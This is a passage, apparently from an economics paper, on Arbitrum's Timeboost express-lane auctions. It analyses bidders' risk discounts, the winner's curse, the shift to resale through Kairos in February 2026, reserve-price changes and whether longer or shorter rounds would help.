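The firms could evidently tell a busy hour from a quiet one, but not which minutes within an hour would be profitable. The ordinary correlations are low at every horizon because a few very volatile periods brought in far more than one would expect from the bids. For August 2025 alone, the correlation for one-hour windows was 0.88.

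Poor forecasts make the prize riskier, but they do not by themselves lower a risk-neutral bidder's average bid. They make her bids vary less than the profits do, because she bids close to the average profit when she knows little. Mamageishvili and colleagues note that noisy signals need not mean low revenue in a common-value auction if the bidders are risk-neutral and compete. They list risk aversion, limits on capital and private differences in the ability to exploit the minute as possible complications, but they do not try to measure risk aversion.

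Noisy signals also worsen the winner's curse, which could in principle produce a discount that grows with uncertainty. With two bidders, this effect should be small under the second-price rule. Suppose two firms estimate the minute's profit, each estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere within $10 of the true value, and neither firm has other information. Each firm bids as if its rival had the same estimate. Two matching estimates give no reason to think that either is too high, so each firm bids its estimate. Under the same rule, each of the four oil companies bid $25 million below its estimate. Since the median Timeboost auction had two bids, shading for the winner's curse probably explains less of any discount there than it would in an auction with many bidders.

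It is unclear how much of the prize's value was common to the bidders. If the runner-up's signal contains information about the profit, the price paid may predict profits better than the winning bid does. For minutes that Wintermute won, the correlation with profit is 0.35 for the price paid and 0.32 for the winning bid. For Selini's minutes, it is 0.11 for the price paid and 0.12 for the winning bid. Mamageishvili and colleagues regard the comparison as suggestive at best, and differences this small could easily come from how they estimate profits. Ko and Park assume that a bid is the bidder's own valuation. If the value was partly common, this assumption is wrong, and their coefficients mix the bidder's risk aversion with what she thinks her rival knows.

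### The switch to Kairos

Kairos bought whole minutes and resold the head start one transaction at a time, in small auctions held about every 100 milliseconds. It later added a channel for arbitrage with conventional exchanges, whose users paid Kairos outside the blockchain. On 12 February 2026, Wintermute and Selini stopped bidding against each other in Arbitrum's auction and began trading through Kairos.

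For the next six days, Kairos won 99.6% of the minutes. It usually bid a fixed 0.004 ether and paid little more than the reserve of 0.001. On 17 February, an unknown bidder started to raise Kairos's costs by bidding 0.00397 ether, just below Kairos's bid. This bidder set the price in 1,238 auctions and won only 13. Under the second-price rule, a losing bidder pays nothing but can raise a rival's price, so a bid can be far from what the bidder thinks the prize is worth.

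On 18 February Arbitrum raised the reserve to 0.0075 ether, and only 194 minutes received a bid in the following week. Earlier that month, half of Wintermute's bids had been at least that high. Part of the change may be due to calmer markets, but the firms also had less reason to bid, because Arbitrum delayed nobody when a minute went unsold, so neither firm was at a disadvantage. Arbitrum restored the old reserve on 25 February. The next table compares the auctions before the switch with those from 25 February to 12 March, using figures from Mamageishvili and colleagues.

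| | 1–12 February | 25 February – 12 March |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes won by Kairos | 1.4% | 78.4% |
| Wintermute's median bid, ether | 0.0075 | 0.0027 |
| Selini's median bid, ether | 0.0062 | 0.0021 |
| Kairos's median bid, ether | 0.0069 | 0.0182 |
| Median price paid, as a share of the winning bid | 62.7% | 14.8% |
| Price paid, as a share of fast-lane profits | 12.5% | 6.7% |

The two firms' median bids fell by about two-thirds, while their total trading profits stayed roughly the same. In a regression of their bids on volatility, they would suddenly appear to pay much less for the same opportunities, but there is no reason to think they had become more risk-averse. Losing the auction mattered less because a firm that could use the fast lane through Kairos gained little extra from winning the minute itself.

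Mamageishvili and colleagues consider three reasons why a resale market might succeed. Reselling could direct the head start to whoever could use it best at each moment, let traders decide whether to buy after seeing an opportunity, or let the main bidders avoid competing with each other. If either of the first two reasons had been important, total profits should have risen and new traders should have appeared. Instead, the same two firms earned about as much as before and Arbitrum received less, which fits weaker competition best. They do not claim that the firms had an agreement. *When Ahead-of-Time Allocation Fails*, their summary for a wider audience, adds that selling in advance may have made the problem worse by keeping out traders who could have won only occasionally.

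Risk aversion could also have contributed to the switch. Before February, Wintermute and Selini had to commit to a price before the minute began. Afterwards, Kairos did so and bore the risk that the minute would be quiet. A risk-averse firm would pay to avoid that risk, and Kairos's high bids would make sense if it worried less about the risk or was buying for both firms at once. The payments that could show how much the firms gave up are private. Kairos spent $151,302 in Arbitrum's auction between 1 February and 12 March, while the payments visible on the blockchain totalled only $8,001.

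The episode also affected long-run revenue. In the discussion of *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), the proposal to end Timeboost, Entropy Advisors estimated that the auction had raised about $7.46 million in total but was raising only about $2 million a year after the switch. A smaller trader in the discussion said so few firms had bid because Wintermute had enough capital to exploit a whole minute of opportunities. The smaller trader could use only some of them and considered bidding hopeless. Such a difference in β lowers a bid even without risk aversion.

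Arbitrum could also have set a higher reserve price in volatile minutes. Mamageishvili and colleagues calculate that, if bids had stayed the same, a reserve proportional to the variance just before the auction closed would have brought in at least 80% of the total winning bids between August 2025 and January 2026. Offchain Labs' *Announcement of Dynamic Reserve Price Change* (2026) introduced a reserve that changed every minute, starting on 27 April.

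### Would longer rounds have reduced the discount?

Ko and Park suggest selling the head start for an hour or a day at a time, because volatility is easier to forecast over longer periods. The forecast would be more accurate in percentage terms. But under their mean-variance formula, the discounts for independent minutes add up just as the profits do, so the discount would stay the same share of expected profit.

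Suppose a minute brings in $20 on average with a standard deviation of $20, and the bidder has a ρ of 0.01 per dollar. She subtracts 0.005 × 400, or $2, which is 10% of the average. An hour brings in $1,200 with a variance of 24,000, so she subtracts $120, which is also 10%.

Profits from minutes in the same hour are not independent, because volatility clusters. Suppose that a shock with a standard deviation of $5, such as an unexpected wave of selling, affects every minute of the hour equally. If the variance of a single minute is still 400, the variance of the hour rises to 112,500, and the bidder now subtracts $562, or 47% of the average profit. Longer rounds would therefore increase the discount.

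Longer rounds would reduce the risk discount if bidders judged each auction separately and subtracted an amount proportional to the spread of outcomes, as in Balzer and Rosato's model of loss aversion. With the degree of loss aversion used earlier, the deduction would be about 17% of the average profit for a one-minute round and 2% for an hour-long round, if results were independent from minute to minute. But longer rounds would require more capital and make bidders commit to a price further in advance. Bidders relied heavily on the most recent minute's results, which would be out of date for most of an hour-long round.

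Messias and Ferreira Torres recommend shorter rounds. They find that the winner used the fast lane in only 10.7% of the blocks in an average minute. A shorter round would cost less and might attract firms that cannot use a whole minute.

Arbitrum has since replaced Timeboost with priority fees, which it began to collect on 23 September 2026 (*Upgrade notice for ArbOS 61*, 2026). Transactions with the highest fees now go first within rounds of 125 milliseconds. Arbitrum's *Introduction to PGA (Priority Gas Auctions)* lists the need to forecast a whole minute among the reasons for the change. Traders now bid after they have seen an opportunity, which removes most of the risk that Ko and Park set out to measure.

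Bidders can pay less even when they face less risk. In July 2025 the blockchain Base replaced one priority-fee auction every two seconds with ten auctions of 200 milliseconds each. In *Priority Gas Auction Cadence and Searcher Competition*, Anchuri, Felten and Mamageishvili (2026) compare 3,032 searchers with 8,053 similarly active other accounts and estimate that the change lowered searchers' fees by 59% of their earlier average. They explain this with a model in which rivals arrive at random, so fewer of them have time to compete for the same opportunity in a shorter auction.
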